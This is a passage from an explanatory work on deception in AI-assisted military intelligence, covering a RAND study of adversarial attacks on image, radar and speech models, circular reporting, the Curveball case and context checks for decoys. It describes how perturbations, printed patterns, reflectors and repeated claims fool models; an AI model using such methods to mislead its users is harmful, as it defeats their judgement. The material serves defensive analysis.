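The crafted inputs in the Chinese scheme come from civilian research. Neural networks, which most image recognition relies on, can give a completely wrong answer after changes to an image that a person would barely notice. In one case, researchers printed a toy turtle with a pattern that made a vision model classify it as a rifle. Thousands of papers on such attacks appeared between 2013 and 2020, most of them about laboratory attacks.

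*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND, examines how much of this would work in a war. In its scenario, the American side uses cameras, radar and intercepted communications to look for a valuable asset that the enemy wants to keep hidden, and AI reviews all three sources. The models tested are now old, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest, but many of the practical obstacles described in the study remain.

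The first experiment measured how much the attacker needs to know. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model to sort tiny pictures, 32 pixels on each side, into ten classes such as cars, dogs and ships. They then altered the pictures with a standard technique called the fast gradient sign method:

altered picture = original picture + ε × sign(gradient)

The gradient shows how the model's error would change if each pixel value became slightly larger. The sign is plus or minus one, depending on which direction of change increases the error, and ε is a small number that limits how far each value moves. Changing one value this way has almost no effect, but changing all 3,072 colour values in a picture of this size can have a large effect.

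An attacker who has the model can calculate the gradient directly. An attacker without it has to train a substitute, compute the changes on that, and hope that they also fool the original. Researchers call this transfer. The model was right 73 per cent of the time on unaltered pictures, and every attack greatly reduced this:

| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The complete model | 8% |
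| Its design and training data | 10% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| Neither | 18% |

An attacker with the complete model reduced its accuracy to slightly below the 10 per cent expected from random guessing among ten classes. Keeping everything secret raised accuracy under attack by only ten percentage points. Zhang and colleagues still recommend secrecy, because an attacker who lacks the training data has to collect and label a substitute set.

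The result probably understates how much an attacker's ignorance of the target model would matter in practice. The pictures in this collection are very similar, so the substitute model may have closely resembled the original. Blurring the attacker's training pictures to imitate a different sensor raised the original model's accuracy under attack only from 18 to 20 per cent, but a real opponent might have much less suitable data. The attacker in the experiment could also change every pixel of the finished picture, which in practice would mean breaking into the network that carries it.

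Two possible defences had serious drawbacks. The first was to divide the training data among three models, use one, and replace it if the enemy stole it. Each model was weaker, and its accuracy under attack from an uninformed opponent was only 10 to 12 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for a single model trained on all the data. The second was to shuffle the pixels in a way that the attacker could not easily copy. This made the attacks much less effective, but reduced the model's accuracy by 20 per cent.

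### Printed patterns on a Jeep

An enemy who has not broken into the network has to put the pattern on a real object. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a Jeep in remote high desert. A professional photographer filmed it from a drone at up to 400 feet (about 120 metres), with and without printed patterns attached to the Jeep or lying beside its route. The researchers then used three models to detect vehicles in the footage. They gave the attacker every advantage, including full knowledge of each model.

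Adding the patterns digitally cut the models' detection rates almost to zero. The printed versions were much less effective. From low heights, they could still make a model locate the Jeep incorrectly, for example by marking it as two separate objects. Above about 100 feet (30 metres), this stopped working because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern clearly.

The models were not ideal for the task. None had a category for Jeeps, and two had been trained on satellite images of towns rather than deserts. One often labelled the Jeep as a building even without a pattern. The patterns might have worked less well against a model trained for the job, or a determined attacker might have designed better ones. In either case, details of a pattern that the camera is too far away to record cannot affect any model.

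Military sensors often operate from much further away than 30 metres. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a pattern would have to be at least as large as a football field to work at such distances, which is too large for a vehicle and easy for people to notice. The attacker also cannot choose the camera's angle. A pattern that works at one scale will probably fail at others, so the defender can analyse each picture at several sizes and compare the results.

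The researchers also argue that even a pattern that worked 99 per cent of the time would not hide a moving vehicle. At 30 frames a second, the model would recognise the vehicle in one frame out of 100, or about once every 3.3 seconds, and software could join these sightings into a track. They acknowledge that this calculation assumes errors in different frames are independent. Neighbouring frames show almost the same view, so a pattern that fools the model in one will often fool it in the next. The gaps between sightings could therefore be much longer, although a change of angle or height would probably end them.

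### Reflectors and altered voices

Painting a pattern does little against imaging radar, which sends out radio pulses and builds a picture from the echoes. Zhang and colleagues therefore studied corner reflectors, cheap metal shapes that return a strong echo and appear as bright spots. They added simulated reflectors to radar images in which military vehicles had been pasted into larger scenes. They scored the detection model by mean average precision, which measures how well it finds vehicles and identifies their types, on a scale up to 100 per cent.

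The model scored 57 per cent without reflectors and 32 per cent with one at the centre of each vehicle. Reflectors in random places had no measurable effect. After retraining on pictures with reflectors, the model scored 56 per cent. Larger reflectors might hide a vehicle completely, but a bright spot in an empty landscape also attracts attention, and the defender might send a camera to look.

Retraining helps only after the defender has noticed the trick. Noticing it is harder when the aim is to hide something, because a successful attack raises no alarm. The study also left out transmitters that can insert false information into a radar picture. These are a more serious threat because they could deceive human analysts as well as software, and an enemy who had them would have little need for tricks that work only on AI.

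The tests on intercepted speech gave the clearest comparison between sophisticated and crude methods. One adversarial technique adds faint noise to a recording so that software transcribes different words. The researchers altered a recording of "we plan on retreating" this way, and the software transcribed it as "continue forward", although a listener heard no difference. They then used clips of 100 Mandarin speakers to test whether several kinds of alteration could stop a model from recognising the speaker.

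The model identified the speaker 82 per cent of the time in the original clips and 70 per cent of the time after the adversarial alteration. Its accuracy was 56 per cent with ordinary static added, 32 per cent with a lower sampling rate, which discards some of the sound, and 75 per cent when the recording was made quieter. The comparison is a little unfair to the adversarial technique, because its inventors designed it to fool transcription software rather than speaker recognition. The adversarial alteration was also harder to detect than the crude ones, which left recognisable traces.

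Its main weakness was that it needed a clean signal. When the researchers sent clips by radio, static made the transcription software fail on altered and unaltered clips alike. A newer technique called FAKEBOB succeeded 70 to 100 per cent of the time with sound played through the air, without access to the model's internals. Zhang and colleagues thought attacks on speech systems might be approaching practical use, but noted that laboratory tests often put the speaker and the microphone side by side in a quiet room.

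### Combining sensors

A printed pattern that confuses a camera does not affect radar or a radio receiver. Zhang and colleagues therefore expect sensor fusion to defeat most such attacks, if the system combines its evidence sensibly. They did not test this experimentally. Their evidence comes from a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when Uber's self-driving test car killed a pedestrian who was walking her bicycle across a road.

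The car had a camera, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. American accident investigators found that its software reclassified the pedestrian at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before the crash. Each time, it treated her as a new object and discarded the record of her earlier movement. When it classified her as "other", it treated her as stationary. It therefore failed to predict that she would cross the car's path, even though the sensors had been detecting something there.

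Zhang and colleagues conclude that a simple majority vote among sensors is unsafe, because two of the three sensor systems failed to detect the pedestrian correctly. They recommend that a system keep a continuous record of each object and add every new detection to it, even when the sensors disagree about what the object is. A military system built this way would keep its record of a vehicle-sized object moving along a road even if one camera labelled the object a building.

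The crash is a useful warning about software design, but it was an accident. An enemy who knows which sensors a system combines can try to fool them all, and the crash cannot show how well the recommended design would resist that.

### Why simpler methods may be enough

Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks designed to hide objects from AI pose less risk to American forces than academic research implies. The attacker must know a lot and often cannot deliver the attack, and cheaper methods often work better; static, for example, did more damage than carefully computed noise. The countermeasures that Defense One and Dolan described in 2025 are also mostly physical, such as nets, coatings, inflatables and false radio signals, although the Chinese scheme includes attacks on the models themselves.

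GamesRadar+'s *Two marines fooled a military AI using a classic Metal Gear Solid* technique retells an anecdote from Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds*, in which eight US Marines tried to approach an AI targeting system across 300 metres. Some got past it by hiding under a cardboard box. A human guard would have noticed a moving box at once. A current model that can describe a whole scene might notice it too, but the story shows that an attacker can find a gap in a model's training without knowing anything about its mathematics.

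The RAND study tested ways of hiding things and left decoys for later work, partly because time and money were limited. Its reassuring conclusion doesn't apply to Zhurihe, where Red won by giving Blue too much to see. Zhang and colleagues note that many false targets could overwhelm the people who check a system's detections, until they have to ignore the AI. They add that a defender can use the decoys it has identified to train a better model. This favours a defender who can inspect the ground afterwards, but an army firing at long range often can't.

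Decoys also weaken the argument for combining sensors. A printed pattern exploits one kind of model, so a different kind of sensor will usually expose it. But a good decoy gun can look like a gun to a camera, reflect radar like one, and stand beside a transmitter that imitates an artillery unit's radio signals. All three sensors would then indicate real artillery, and a fusion system that treated their readings as independent confirmations would become more confident in the wrong answer.

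## Independent corroboration

A single decoy can fool several kinds of sensor at once. Agreement between sources therefore protects a defender only when the sources are independent, meaning that they do not draw on each other and no one deceiver could control them all.

A news site that copies a social media post is not independent of it. Two double agents who have never met are not independent either if the same side controls both. In Operation Fortitude, the Germans took Brutus's report as confirmation of Garbo's, although Britain controlled both agents. Independence also depends on what the deceiver can fake. A purchased satellite picture and a ship's position signal are independent if the deceiver is a forger on social media, but not if the deceiver is a navy that can build dummy ships and broadcast false positions for them.

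In probability, two sources are independent if, once we know whether an attack is coming, one source's report does not change the chance of any particular report from the other. Their likelihood ratios can then be multiplied. Two honest observers who both see real tanks will agree without violating this condition, but a staged display violates it because it makes both of them wrong at the same time.

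### Why three agreeing sources can be worth less than one

In the earlier example, the chance of an attack was 5 per cent, or odds of 1 to 19. A source reported massed vehicles 80 per cent of the time when an attack was coming and 4 per cent of the time when none was, which gave a likelihood ratio of 20. Suppose three such sources report massed vehicles: a satellite picture, posts by local residents and intercepted radio traffic. If a model treats them as independent, it multiplies the three ratios to get 8,000. The odds become 8,000 to 19, a chance of about 99.8 per cent.

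Now suppose that an opponent who plans no attack stages the signs for all three sources together 30 per cent of the time. The calculation needs some further assumptions:

- Staging always fools all three sources.
- Without staging, each source makes its mistakes separately, so the chance of three false reports at once is 0.04 × 0.04 × 0.04, or 0.0064 per cent.
- When an attack is coming, each source has its own 80 per cent chance of noticing, so all three notice 51.2 per cent of the time.
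- A fourth source is as accurate as the others, and the opponent cannot influence it at all.

If no attack is planned, the three sources agree in the 30 per cent of cases with staging, plus a negligible share of the rest. The likelihood ratio is therefore 51.2 divided by 30, or about 1.7. This raises the odds of an attack only from 1:19 to about 1.7:19, a chance of about 8 per cent.

If the fourth source also reports vehicles, it has its usual likelihood ratio of 20. Multiplying 1.7 by 20 gives odds of about 34 to 19, or a chance of about 64 per cent. The source misses 20 per cent of real build-ups and correctly reports nothing in 96 per cent of other cases, so if it looks and finds nothing, its likelihood ratio is 20 divided by 96, or about 0.21. The chance then falls to about 2 per cent.

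| Evidence | How often if an attack is coming | How often if not | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three agree, treated as independent | 51.2% | 0.0064% | 99.8% |
| Three agree, opponent can stage all three | 51.2% | 30.0% | 8% |
| The same, and a fourth source agrees | 41.0% | 1.2% | 64% |
| The same, but the fourth finds nothing | 10.2% | 28.8% | 2% |

In this example, the probability of a real attack is 8 per cent when three sources agree, lower than the 11 per cent from a single source. At least one source misses a real attack almost half the time, but the hypothetical opponent always stages signs for all three. Perfect agreement is therefore about twice as likely when the signs are staged as when an attack is coming. This gives some support to Grabo's remark that an excess of signs can itself be suspicious.

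This calculation has limits because it assumes that staging never fails. If two of the three sources report vehicles and the other does not, that assumption rules out staging, and the chance of an attack rises to 86 per cent. Real deceptions fail in places, and an opponent who knew that a model used this calculation would deliberately leave a gap. The more reliable result is that another source within the opponent's reach adds almost no evidence, while a source outside it can change the answer completely. A second source outside the opponent's reach, if it agreed too, would raise the 64 per cent to about 97.

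Deception gets harder as the target gains more channels of information, but, within limits, the more of those channels the deceiver controls, the more likely the target is to believe the deception. Writers on deception call this rule of thumb Jones's lemma, after R. V. Jones, who ran British scientific intelligence in the Second World War.

### Circular reporting

A deceiver needs to control only one channel if others will repeat its claim. Suppose someone posts that 40 tanks have crossed a bridge. A local website reports it, a news agency cites the website, an allied government includes it in a summary, and a chatbot repeats the summary. An assessment model that collects all five items has only one observation, or none if the post was false. This is circular reporting, in which one claim returns through several channels and is counted as several confirmations.

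Most circular reporting is innocent. News organisations routinely reprint agency stories and press releases, and allied governments share assessments without always naming the source, often to protect it. These practices make it hard for anyone counting corroborating reports to see that several came from the same source.

### Curveball

The best-documented failure of corroboration began with an Iraqi who arrived in Germany in November 1999 and asked for asylum. The man, whom American agencies knew as Curveball, told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile factories. *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007) traces how his story passed from the Germans to the US Defense Intelligence Agency and then to the CIA. The Germans would not let the CIA question him, and only one American official met him before the war. In February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell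 told the UN Security Council that other sources had "corroborated" his eyewitness account. American investigators later found no evidence that the factories had existed.

The supporting evidence was narrower than it looked. Curveball's interviews produced almost 100 reports, and three other human sources each provided one report about mobile facilities. The Defense Intelligence Agency declared one of the three a fabricator in May 2002. It issued a warning but did not withdraw his report, so analysts who did not remember the warning started using the report again two months later. Another of the three took back his story in October 2003, after the invasion.

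The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Was Warned About Defector’s Unreliability* reports that the CIA also had satellite photographs of farm buildings where Curveball said the trucks were hidden. An analyst told the Senate that the agency had counted these as corroboration, even though it "couldn't find any evidence" of the factories there. The photographs confirmed that he knew about some buildings, which would be nearly as likely if he was lying as if he was telling the truth, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1.

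At another site, the pictures showed a wall across the path that Curveball said the trailers used. Analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites. They expected deception because Iraq had hidden weapons programmes before, so they set aside evidence that contradicted Curveball. Heuer had described this danger two decades earlier.

Allied agencies had also judged the core of Curveball's story reliable, but they too were assessing his statements. The clearest case of circular corroboration came after the invasion, when troops found two trailers. Shown photographs, Curveball pointed out parts that resembled those he had described. Analysts had learned from his story what to look for, and their interpretation of the trailers then seemed to confirm it. Investigators later concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

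According to the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*, UN weapons inspectors, who were outside this circle, gathered evidence shortly before the war that disproved Curveball's account, and the White House ignored it. The inspectors were in the position of the fourth source that looks and finds nothing. Iraq's skill at hiding things justified giving their findings less weight, but not ignoring them.

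Who knew about the doubts is still disputed. Tyler Drumheller, the CIA's European division chief, said he had warned the agency's leaders before Powell's speech. The director, George Tenet, and his deputy, John McLaughlin, denied it. Prados finds their denials hard to reconcile with the other evidence. Drumheller had at first thought the doubts unimportant because he assumed other reporting supported the assessment. This seems an ordinary mistake that a list of the underlying sources would have corrected.

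Curveball was probably not part of an enemy deception. The CIA thought he had lied to get permanent asylum, and its investigators found no sign that any organisation was directing him. His case shows that agencies can badly misjudge corroboration even when nobody is fabricating it. A state that wanted them to believe the story could have supplied a more convincing second witness. The presidential WMD Commission (2005) concluded that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons, and that repeating questionable data in daily briefings had made the case seem stronger than it was.

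### Why repetition persuades people and models

People rate a statement as truer when they have heard it before, even if the source is poor. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. Peta Masters and three colleagues tried to make it measurable by computer in *Inside Deception*, a short paper in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026).

Specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, marketing and psychology examined 21 factors that help people deceive each other. They concentrated on two, urgency and repetition through several channels. For repetition, they proposed that a system track the number of messages, the time between them, the number of sources and how closely the messages match. Repeats from the same source would raise the estimated strength of belief logarithmically, so each would count for less than the one before. Confirmation from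 additional sources would raise it linearly.

These rules describe how a fallible human observer comes to believe something. They are meant for a program that imitates such an observer and can warn that someone may be deceiving it. They would be dangerous as rules for deciding what is true, because they give each new source full credit regardless of who controls it. A high score also can't distinguish a deception from a real event, since many channels will report a real invasion too.

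Masters and colleagues propose the measure but did not test it, and it needs more work. Their combined formula squares the number of messages, so each extra message counts for more than the last, which doesn't fit the logarithmic rule. The research on people that they cite suggests that the second hearing has the largest effect and that repetition works best with some other items in between, up to about 16.

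Language models have a similar weakness. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 models conflicting facts from invented sources, so that the reputation of a real newspaper could not affect the result. The models preferred information from governments and newspapers over that from individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source's information could reverse the preference. An opponent may therefore not need to imitate a respected outlet if it can post the same claim often enough. All 13 were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the strongest models of late 2026 may well do better.

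A model that can recognise that two documents share an origin may not use that knowledge when weighing them as evidence. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) tested this in medicine, where several publications often report on one clinical trial. Models gave too much credit to evidence from the same trial. The study tested recognition and weighing in separate conversations, so a model that had just identified the shared trial might have weighed the evidence better. The paper also cites Naphade (2026), which found that paraphrases of one document could persuade a model more than separate supporting documents did.

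*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments suggesting that most models are sensitive to at least some kinds of dependence between sources. But it also warns about AI agents that check each other's work. Three agents that use the same underlying model, search the same documents or rely on the same tool may provide much less independent information than their three separate answers suggest.

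### Recording where a claim came from

Much of the work of checking whether reports are independent is bookkeeping, which software should do well. When an item arrives, the system can record who or what first observed the event and everyone who passed the report on. If the item copies or cites another, the system links the two. It then groups all the items that trace back to the same observation and counts each group once.

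Such links would have helped with Curveball. The warning about the fabricator was a separate document, and American agencies had no electronic way to find every assessment that relied on his report. With the links, withdrawing a report could automatically flag everything built on it, so nobody would have to remember the warning.

Public posts and articles often don't name their origin, so a system has to infer it. The obvious method is to compare embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and treat similar texts as copies, but this can discard the confirmation an analyst needs. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) found that independent reports of the same event scored nearly as similar to the original story as rewritten copies did. The paper instead compares the names and quotations in the texts. Two reporters at the same scene will describe the same event but are less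 likely to choose the same quotes.

The system must then decide how much a second report from the same family should count. An exact copy should add nothing, but a second person's separate reading of the same blurred photograph should add a little, because it may correct the first. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) compares several remedies, including removing duplicates and discounting overlapping reports, with the exact answers from Bayes' rule. Keeping one report per family is simple and prevents double counting, but it loses whatever the second reading added.

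Telling a model about the sources can also make it give less weight to evidence that is not a copy. In earlier work that the paper cites, the reduction was 0.04 to 0.12 on the log-odds scale, which seems small given that a single source with a likelihood ratio of 20 adds about 3.

The record of an item's origin has to come from the system's own handling of the item, because anyone can write a false origin into a text. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* reports experiments in which a claimed source changed how much weight models gave to evidence, even when nothing authenticated the claim.

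Even a perfect record of which reports were copied from others won't show whether one opponent staged what several sources reported. It could correctly list a satellite picture, a ship signal and a radio intercept as having three separate origins, even though the same opponent parked the dummies, broadcast the signal and wrote the radio script. For each source, analysts also have to ask what the opponent would have had to do to produce the report, and whether the opponent could have done it. The answers can go into the same record, but they are judgements about the opponent's abilities and can be wrong.

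### What secret collection adds

Classified collection may offer a source that the opponent can't manipulate, since he may not know what it can detect or when. Intercepted orders can be especially valuable, because an army that is only pretending to prepare an attack has to issue instructions for the pretence, and these may reveal it.

Secrecy alone doesn't make a source independent. Britain controlled all of Germany's secret agents in wartime England. A secret source may also get its information from public material. Before the Iraq war, a CIA officer questioned whether some of what Curveball knew came from openly available material. When a secret report agrees with a public one, the agency has to check that the secret report wasn't based on the public one.

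An assessment model can scan public data widely and then pass a narrow question to classified collectors, such as whether the vehicles in a particular wood give off engine heat. It would probably be better not to show the collectors the model's answer. The analysts who examined the Iraqi trailers already knew what they were supposed to find. Secret collection is scarce, so an agency can't check every alarm this way. Acting on the result may also reveal the sensor to the opponent, who can then prepare for it.

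### The case for human sources

Mulligan (2026) argues in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, published in the CIA's journal, that a person who knows what really happened becomes more useful if an opponent can fill electronic channels with convincing fakes. Mulligan is a RAND researcher who used to recruit and run agents for the CIA.

His best example is about telephone calls. Suppose that a hostile government uses AI to generate ten fake calls for every important call its officials make. An eavesdropper who can't tell them apart should expect only one call in eleven to be real. A human agent may know that a particular call took place without knowing what anyone said. Together, the intercept and the agent's report can show what was said on a real call, which makes them far more useful than either alone.

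Mulligan adds that people can report things that never enter an electronic system, such as a leader's intentions. He expects AI to make good technical collection cheap for everyone, so rival states will gain more of their advantage from what only people can obtain. Meeting an agent in person also assures the officer that the message comes from the agent rather than a machine imitating them, although the agent may still be lying.

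In *Anchoring Intelligence*, Krohley (2025) proposes that soldiers on the spot work with academics to write regular, structured reports for the military's AI systems. He argues that the American military now treats such people as sensors that collect data points and doesn't trust them to interpret what they see. He calls human observation the "only reliable way" to cut through synthetic material.

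That goes too far, since free satellite images exposed the false warship tracks and several of the fake craters described earlier, without anyone visiting the sites. Krohley also writes mainly about how local populations think and react, and no army can station a researcher beside the enemy's artillery. But where people do have access, they are very hard to fool up close, because they can tell by touch that a tank is inflatable even if it looks real on camera and radar.

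Human sources can fabricate too, as Curveball did, and Mulligan thinks AI will make this problem worse. An agent who has lost access to secrets but still wants to be paid can give a language model the names of colleagues, the structure of the office and past reports, and get back a plausible new report. Running the model on a private computer would hide this from a watchful government. Until recently, a fabricator usually needed an intelligence service's help to produce convincing photographs or documents, but now anyone can generate them. Volunteers who approach an embassy are a particular problem because most are useless or dishonest, but a few become the most valuable agents.

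AI can also help check agents. Mulligan cites a system that distinguished liars from truth-tellers by their faces with 98 per cent accuracy, though he expects it to be less accurate outside the laboratory. Small drones could confirm that an agent works where he says he does. The same technology also helps the other side's security service follow intelligence officers and find the people they meet, which makes agents harder to run and easier to turn.

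An agent the opponent has turned is worse than no agent. Suppose the fourth source in the earlier calculation is a person, and there is a 25 per cent chance that the opponent controls him. If a controlled agent confirms every staged build-up and denies every real one, the chance of an attack when all four sources agree is 16 per cent instead of 64. That is still twice the 8 per cent without him, so he is worth having, but he adds far less than someone who trusted him would think.

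Human sources are therefore best seen as different from other sources rather than more truthful. Turning an agent takes different work from parking dummy vehicles or flooding a social network with fabricated messages, so an opponent who does one well may fail at the other. When human sources disagree with the others, the analyst at least knows that something needs explaining.

### The cost of waiting

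Corroboration takes time that a defender may not have. An agent may not be able to report for days, and commercial satellite pictures may arrive late, as some did during the war with Iran. If a warning of attack is correct, requiring a fourth source to confirm it before anyone may act could delay the response until it is too late to prevent defeat.

The answer depends on the action. Suppose that being caught unprepared would do 50 times as much harm as a needless alert, and that an alert would prevent all of that harm. At an 8 per cent chance of attack, the expected harm from doing nothing is about four times that of a needless alert, so the commander should raise the alert at once and then look for the fourth source. If that source finds nothing, the chance falls to just under 2 per cent, the expected harm falls to slightly less than that of a needless alert, and the commander can stand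 the troops down. Firing first by mistake could start the war that the commander feared, and even a 64 per cent chance of attack seems far too low to justify that risk.

Opponents can exploit the time pressure too, which is why the workshop on deception chose urgency as its other factor. Masters and colleagues adopt a simple measure from research on decision-making, in which pressure grows with the shortfall in time:

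time pressure = (time needed − time available) ÷ time needed

If confirming a report takes ten hours and the attack seems to be four hours away, the result is 0.6. A system could flag reports that demand action before anyone can check them. But real attacks are urgent too, so urgency alone is weak evidence that a report is false.

Even alerts that require little of the defenders do harm when they happen often. An opponent who regularly stages preparations for war can tire the defenders and wear out their equipment, even if none of them believes that war is certain.

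## Context from other sources: asking whether the whole picture fits

Two satellites and a local resident may all report tanks in the same field, and all three will be wrong if the tanks are inflatable. Corroboration, which means finding another source that reports the same thing, may not expose such decoys. A context check involves working out what else should be visible if the report were true, such as fuel deliveries for the tanks, and looking for it. To pass this check, an opponent has to fake an army's supplies and movements as well as its equipment.

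### Armour near a border

Suppose an assessment model reports 200 armoured vehicles near a border. They might be about to attack, they might be on exercise, or they might be dummies. Each explanation predicts different things elsewhere:

| What to check | If an attack is coming | If it is an exercise | If the vehicles are dummies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel | Large stocks, with tankers making repeated trips | Enough for the exercise | Little or none |
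| Rail traffic | Heavy trains keep arriving, many with ammunition | Trains arrive, then take the units home | Few heavy trains |
| Medical units | Staffed field hospitals with blood | First-aid posts | None |
| Radio patterns | Working headquarters, perhaps followed by silence | Much like earlier exercises | Little traffic, or a scripted imitation |
| Past exercises | Larger, longer or in a different place | Similar size, season and length | May copy an earlier exercise |
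| Politics | Often demands, threats or a crisis | Often announced in advance | Often a concession to be won by bluffing |

Real vehicles need fuel and rail transport for an exercise as well as an attack, so checking for these mostly shows whether the vehicles are real. Medical units and past exercises give a better idea of what the vehicles are for. Politics is easy to follow but also easy to misread, because a leader can threaten war without wanting one.

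Some invented figures show how the checks combine. Suppose the report alone leaves a 10 per cent chance of an attack, 60 per cent of an exercise and 30 per cent of dummies. Analysts then find busy fuel tankers, which they would expect to see 90 per cent of the time before an attack, 70 per cent during an exercise and 10 per cent with dummies. They also find heavy rail traffic, for which the figures are 90, 80 and 10 per cent. Finally they look for field hospitals stocked with blood, which they would expect 80, 5 and 2 per cent of the time. Multiplying each starting chance by these figures, and rescaling the results so that they add up to 100, gives:

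| Evidence so far | Attack | Exercise | Dummies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report of vehicles only | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Fuel and rail traffic found | 19% | 80% | 1% |
| Hospitals found as well | 79% | 21% | under 1% |
| Thorough search finds no hospitals | 5% | 94% | 1% |

Fuel and rail traffic almost rule out dummies but barely help to distinguish an attack from an exercise. Most of the evidence for that distinction comes from whether the analysts find hospitals. The calculation assumes that the opponent isn't faking the fuel, trains or hospitals.

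In *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College study, Pfaff (2026) imagines soldiers using a model in much the same way. The model detects that some armoured vehicles are too spread out for defence and too irregularly spaced for an attack. The soldiers suspect that the vehicles are a feint or are protecting something valuable, such as air defences. They have the model search for radio signals and supply vehicles that would fit either explanation, and it also searches for precedents. Pfaff points out that a person can use the sensor data to check whether a model has correctly identified a tank, but not to check its judgement about the enemy's intentions. The person can at least check for the signs that each explanation predicts.

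### Signs that are costly to fake

A sign is strong evidence of an attack if a bluffer would lose much more by producing it than an attacker would. Expense alone isn't enough, since a big exercise trains the army even if no attack follows. Moving blood toward the front is stronger evidence, because blood keeps for only about six weeks in a refrigerator and hospitals elsewhere need it. A bluffer would waste most of that blood, while an army that expects heavy casualties needs it there.

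Russia's build-up around Ukraine in early 2022 is the best-known example. In late January, three American officials told Reuters that Russia had moved blood supplies close to the border, according to VOA's *Officials Say Russia Moved Blood Supplies Near Ukraine, Adding to US Concern* (2022). Ben Hodges, a retired American general, said that this didn't guarantee an attack, but that Russia wouldn't attack without blood supplies in place. If he was right, reliable evidence that there was no blood near the border would have nearly ruled out an imminent attack. The less often armies move blood supplies without attacking, the more strongly their presence suggested an attack.

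Ukraine's defence ministry rejected the story. Euromaidan Press' *Reports about Russian blood supplies on Ukraine border may be psyops* (2022) quotes a statement that the ministry's monitoring had recorded no such movement, and that such stories were psychological warfare meant to spread panic. The ministry's objection was partly fair. Moving blood is expensive, but unnamed officials can claim it has been moved without anyone spending money, so the argument about cost applies only once somebody has confirmed that the blood is there. However, the ministry gave no evidence that Russia had planted the story, and Russia invaded on 24 February.

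Field hospitals were easier for outsiders to check. Axios' *Satellite images show increased Russian military buildup near Ukraine* (2022) described new equipment, likely including field hospitals, in Crimea, Belarus and western Russia on 11 February. RFE/RL's *Satellite Photos Show Bolstering Of Russian Forces And Supplies Around Ukraine* shows a new field hospital at a garrison near Belgorod on 21 February, three days before the invasion. A satellite can photograph the tents but not the surgeons or blood inside, so a field hospital would be fairly easy to fake with empty tents.

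Other signs didn't fit an exercise either. In *Russia's War in Ukraine*, Muzyka (2022) counts 20 to 25 Russian battalion tactical groups near Ukraine before March 2021 and four or five times as many by the end of January 2022, and treats a new regiment equipped from storage as a key indicator. In *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021*, Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner (2024) add that important units stayed in Belarus with large stocks of ammunition after the Zapad-2021 exercise, when they should have gone home.

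### Why some analysts still expected no invasion

People who checked the context carefully could still reach the wrong answer. In *How likely is large-scale war in Ukraine?*, Zagorodnyuk, Frolova and Pavliuchyk listed mobile hospitals as an indicator and saw no sign on 23 January that Russia's medical services were ready. They counted about 127,000 Russian troops, thought a full-scale invasion would need several hundred thousand, and concluded that one was unlikely. According to Euromaidan Press' *Full-scale invasion of Ukraine still unlikely, yet local escalation probable* (2022), they and a fourth colleague still held that view on 12 February, although published satellite images already showed likely field hospitals by then.

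Russia had not assembled as many troops as the analysts thought it needed, and its failure to take Kyiv suggests that their estimate was roughly right. Their mistake was to assume that Moscow would make the same calculation. French military intelligence made a similar mistake. It followed the build-up closely but thought that conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous cost" and that Russia had other options. Gustafson and colleagues call this mirror imaging, which means assuming that an opponent reasons as you do. A model could easily make the same error if it assesses whether an invasion would be sensible and then uses the answer as evidence of whether one is coming.

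American and British agencies judged the threat correctly, but this doesn't show how useful the medical signs were. US officials said they had also penetrated Russia's political and military leadership, which would have been far more informative than a medical tent near Belgorod. Even so, the Americans gave wrong dates for the attack, including 16 February. Signs of preparation can show that an army is ready to attack, but its leaders may not make the final decision until hours or days beforehand.

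### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Analysts usually pick the most likely explanation and look for evidence that supports it. This is risky because the same evidence often fits other explanations just as well. Heuer's *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* (1999) sets out an alternative in eight steps. For the armour near the border, it would work like this:

1. List the possible explanations, preferably with colleagues who have different views. Here they are an attack, an exercise and dummies.
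2. List the evidence and assumptions for and against each one, including signs that should be there but aren't.
3. Make a table with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one piece of evidence at a time and mark whether it fits each explanation.
4. Reword the explanations if necessary, and remove evidence that doesn't help to choose between them.
5. Try to disprove each explanation. The one with the least evidence against it is probably the best, even if another has more evidence in its favour.
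6. Find the few items on which the conclusion depends, and consider what would follow if they were wrong or if the opponent had manipulated them.
7. Report how likely every explanation is, not just the favourite.
8. Name future events that would show that the situation is changing.

Heuer compares evidence that fits every explanation to a high temperature, from which a doctor can tell that a patient is ill but not which illness it is. Missing signs need particular care in Step 2. A sign may be missing because the event hasn't happened, the sign is hard to observe, the opponent is hiding it, or nobody looked.

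Heuer wanted analysts to keep deception as a possible explanation even without evidence for it, because a competent deceiver leaves little evidence. He thought they should reject it only after disproving it or after a systematic search found nothing. The claim that an opponent is being deceptive predicts almost nothing, so it helps to specify how. For example, if the opponent is using dummies to draw reserves north, nobody will refuel them.

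### Checklists for deception

Four checklists help analysts decide when to take deception seriously. The Mind Collection's *Deception Detection* credits them to Randy Pherson, a former intelligence analyst. They cover:

- **Motive, opportunity and means.** What would the opponent gain, how could they get false information to us, and do they have the skill and equipment?
- **Past practice.** Has this opponent used similar deceptions before?
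- **Control of sources.** Could the opponent control or influence the people and sensors that supplied the information?
- **Evaluation of evidence.** Is the information accurate, does it conflict with other evidence, and is anything missing that should be there?

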